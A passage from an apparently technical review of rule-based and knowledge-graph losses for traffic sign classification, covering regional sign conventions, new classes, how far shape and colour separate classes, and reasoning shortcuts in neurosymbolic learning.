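| New photographs | 49.3% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 52.5% |
| Art and cartoons | 20.6% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 30.0% |
| Sketches | 12.3% | 22.3% | 24.3% | 27.7% |
| Difficult photographs | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

On sketches, the graph-trained network gained 15.4 points over cross-entropy. A similar loss without a graph accounted for 10.0 of those points, class vectors taken from ordinary text for another 2.0, and the graph itself for the remaining 3.4. Monka and colleagues could not test these text-based vectors on signs, because they do not include an entry for each sign class.

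Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Visual Representation Learning with Multi-modal Prior Knowledge for Image Classification*, extended the idea to German, Chinese and Russian signs. Each relation in their graph is also a vector, so adding the vector for "has the shape of" to the vector for a warning sign should give a result close to the vector for "triangle". They report an average improvement of 4.1% on signs. Their method also adds synthetic pictures of shapes, colours and icons to the training set, so the gain may come partly from the extra images.

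Warning signs have a white background in Germany and a yellow one in China. Their graph can handle this difference, which a fixed table of rules cannot, because it contains separate German and Chinese versions of a sign under a common parent, which can hold the facts that both share. Suppose instead that a network trained with the German rule "warning implies white" sees a Chinese warning sign and correctly gives 0.9 to "warning" and 0.05 to "white". The semantic loss is −log(1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 1.93, a large penalty for a correct answer. A system that checks rules at prediction time might reject the sign. A rule loss involves no such check, but it may have taught the network to rely on a white background.

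A sign's meaning varies less between countries than its appearance. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which uses 34 Russian signs in a driving simulation, therefore checks whether other countries have signs or markings that impose the same driving rule, whatever they look like. Rules about appearance need a separate table for each signage convention, and *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) notes that earlier research had largely neglected the differences between conventions.

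The benchmark in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a suitable test for rule losses because it removes a whole region from the training data and then tests on that region's signs. Training the same network with and without a rule loss on this benchmark would directly test whether the rule loss improves generalisation to a new region. The comparison should include *TSCLIP* (2024), which adapts a vision-language model to signs from many regions and puts the rules into written prompts.

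### New classes

Rules about attributes seem well suited to new classes, because a person can describe an unfamiliar sign without photographs of it. A network trained to recognise horses and stripes might recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". This works only if the new class combines familiar attributes.

Many signs do not meet this condition. The German benchmark has no 40 speed limit sign, which would have the same shape and colours as twelve of its classes. A German parking sign is a blue square, but the benchmark has no upright square signs, so a shape head trained on it would normally have no output for "square". A rule loss like RLDL's may make matters worse, since it trains the network to predict only the combinations in its table.

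Other methods avoid a fixed set of outputs. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) compares photographs with clean template pictures of signs, using written descriptions and no training images. Monka and colleagues' network can take the vector for a new class from the graph, but they retrained it on a small number of labelled Chinese signs before testing how well it adapts.

### How many signs shape and colour can separate

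Even for known German signs, shape and colour identify only 4 of the 43 classes and leave the others in groups of 15, 12, 8 and 4. A system that read every shape and colour perfectly but guessed within each group would get those 4 classes right plus one from each group, or 8 of the 43.

Counting pairs gives a more favourable result. The 43 classes form 903 pairs, and the pairs that shape and colour cannot separate number

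105 + 66 + 28 + 6 = 205

for the four groups. Shape and colour therefore separate 698 pairs, or 77%. But a network is more likely to confuse signs that look alike, so the remaining 205 pairs probably include most of its ordinary mistakes.

This also limits what a classifier can learn from rules without labels. Someone still has to label enough numbers and icons, which are the first details lost in a small or blurred photograph.

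### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy every rule while its attributes mean the wrong things. This is a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network learns two attributes, "red" and "octagon", without attribute labels. Its training images show only stop signs and blue "keep right" signs, and it has two rules:

- A stop sign is red and an octagon.
- A "keep right" sign is neither red nor an octagon.

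Suppose the network swaps the attributes, so that its "red" output responds to eight corners and its "octagon" output responds to the colour red.

| Sign | Correct "red" | Correct "octagon" | Swapped "red" | Swapped "octagon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Keep right | no | no | no | no |
| Speed limit | yes | no | no | yes |

Swapping the network's "red" and "octagonal" outputs makes no difference on either training sign, so the rule loss is the same and training does not favour the correct version. The error appears only on a speed limit sign, which the network classifies as octagonal and not red. Adding speed limit signs to the training set, with the rule that they are red and not octagonal, would rule out the swap.

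Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) turn this into a search problem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They treat the meaning of each output as unknown and look for every assignment of meanings that satisfies all the rules. If only the intended assignment does, the rules exclude shortcuts. Their program first checks that the intended assignment obeys the rules, then forbids it and searches for another that also obeys them.

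In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments satisfy both rules, but only one is correct, and the other seven are shortcuts. Labels can remove these shortcuts. If a person confirms that the first output means 0, the last must mean 3, and only two assignments remain. A second label, for either middle output, leaves only the correct assignment.

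Testing only for swaps can miss other wrong assignments that satisfy the rules. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three outputs for the digits 0, 1 and 2, where each output must be one higher than the previous one and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but the assignments (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules just as (0, 1, 2) does.

Takemura and colleagues applied the method to eight benchmark tasks. Four used handwritten digits and had between 1 and 35 shortcuts. Requiring every output to have a different meaning reduced this to one or none. Two driving tasks with 21 outputs each still had at least 10,000 shortcuts, the most the program would count. The driving figures may overstate the problem, because each driving task was represented by a few synthetic examples, and a full training set could rule out more shortcuts.

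A second program repairs a set of rules by setting the meaning of one output per round. On one driving task, it had to set the meaning of all 21 outputs. On the other, it reportedly did not succeed within 100 rounds. As described, the method should need at most 21, because each round sets a new output and setting all 21 leaves only the intended assignment. The paper attributes the failure to weak rules, but a fault in the program seems more likely.

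### When attribute labels remove the problem

Attribute labels can prevent shortcuts, but only if some labelled images show one attribute without the other. In the example with two signs, labelling every image for "red" and "octagon" would not help, because both labels are "yes" on every stop sign and "no" on every "keep right" sign. A single speed limit sign labelled "red, not an octagon" would conflict with the swap, but a network needs more than one such image to learn the difference reliably.

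The full German benchmark has many red signs that are not octagons, so its labels rule out this swap. But other attributes still coincide. The stop sign is the only octagon and the only sign with the word "STOP", so an "octagon" output can respond to the letters and still agree with every label. It would miss the shape of an octagonal sign that reads "ALTO". More photographs of the same signs, with labels copied from a table, cannot correct this, but pictures of blank octagons or of "STOP" on other shapes could.

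Rules help most when attribute labels are missing, but that is also when the network can most easily learn the wrong meanings for its attributes. A reasonable compromise is to label a small, varied set of images in which the attributes occur separately and to apply the rule loss to a larger unlabelled set. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with an entropy-penalty baseline on traffic signs.
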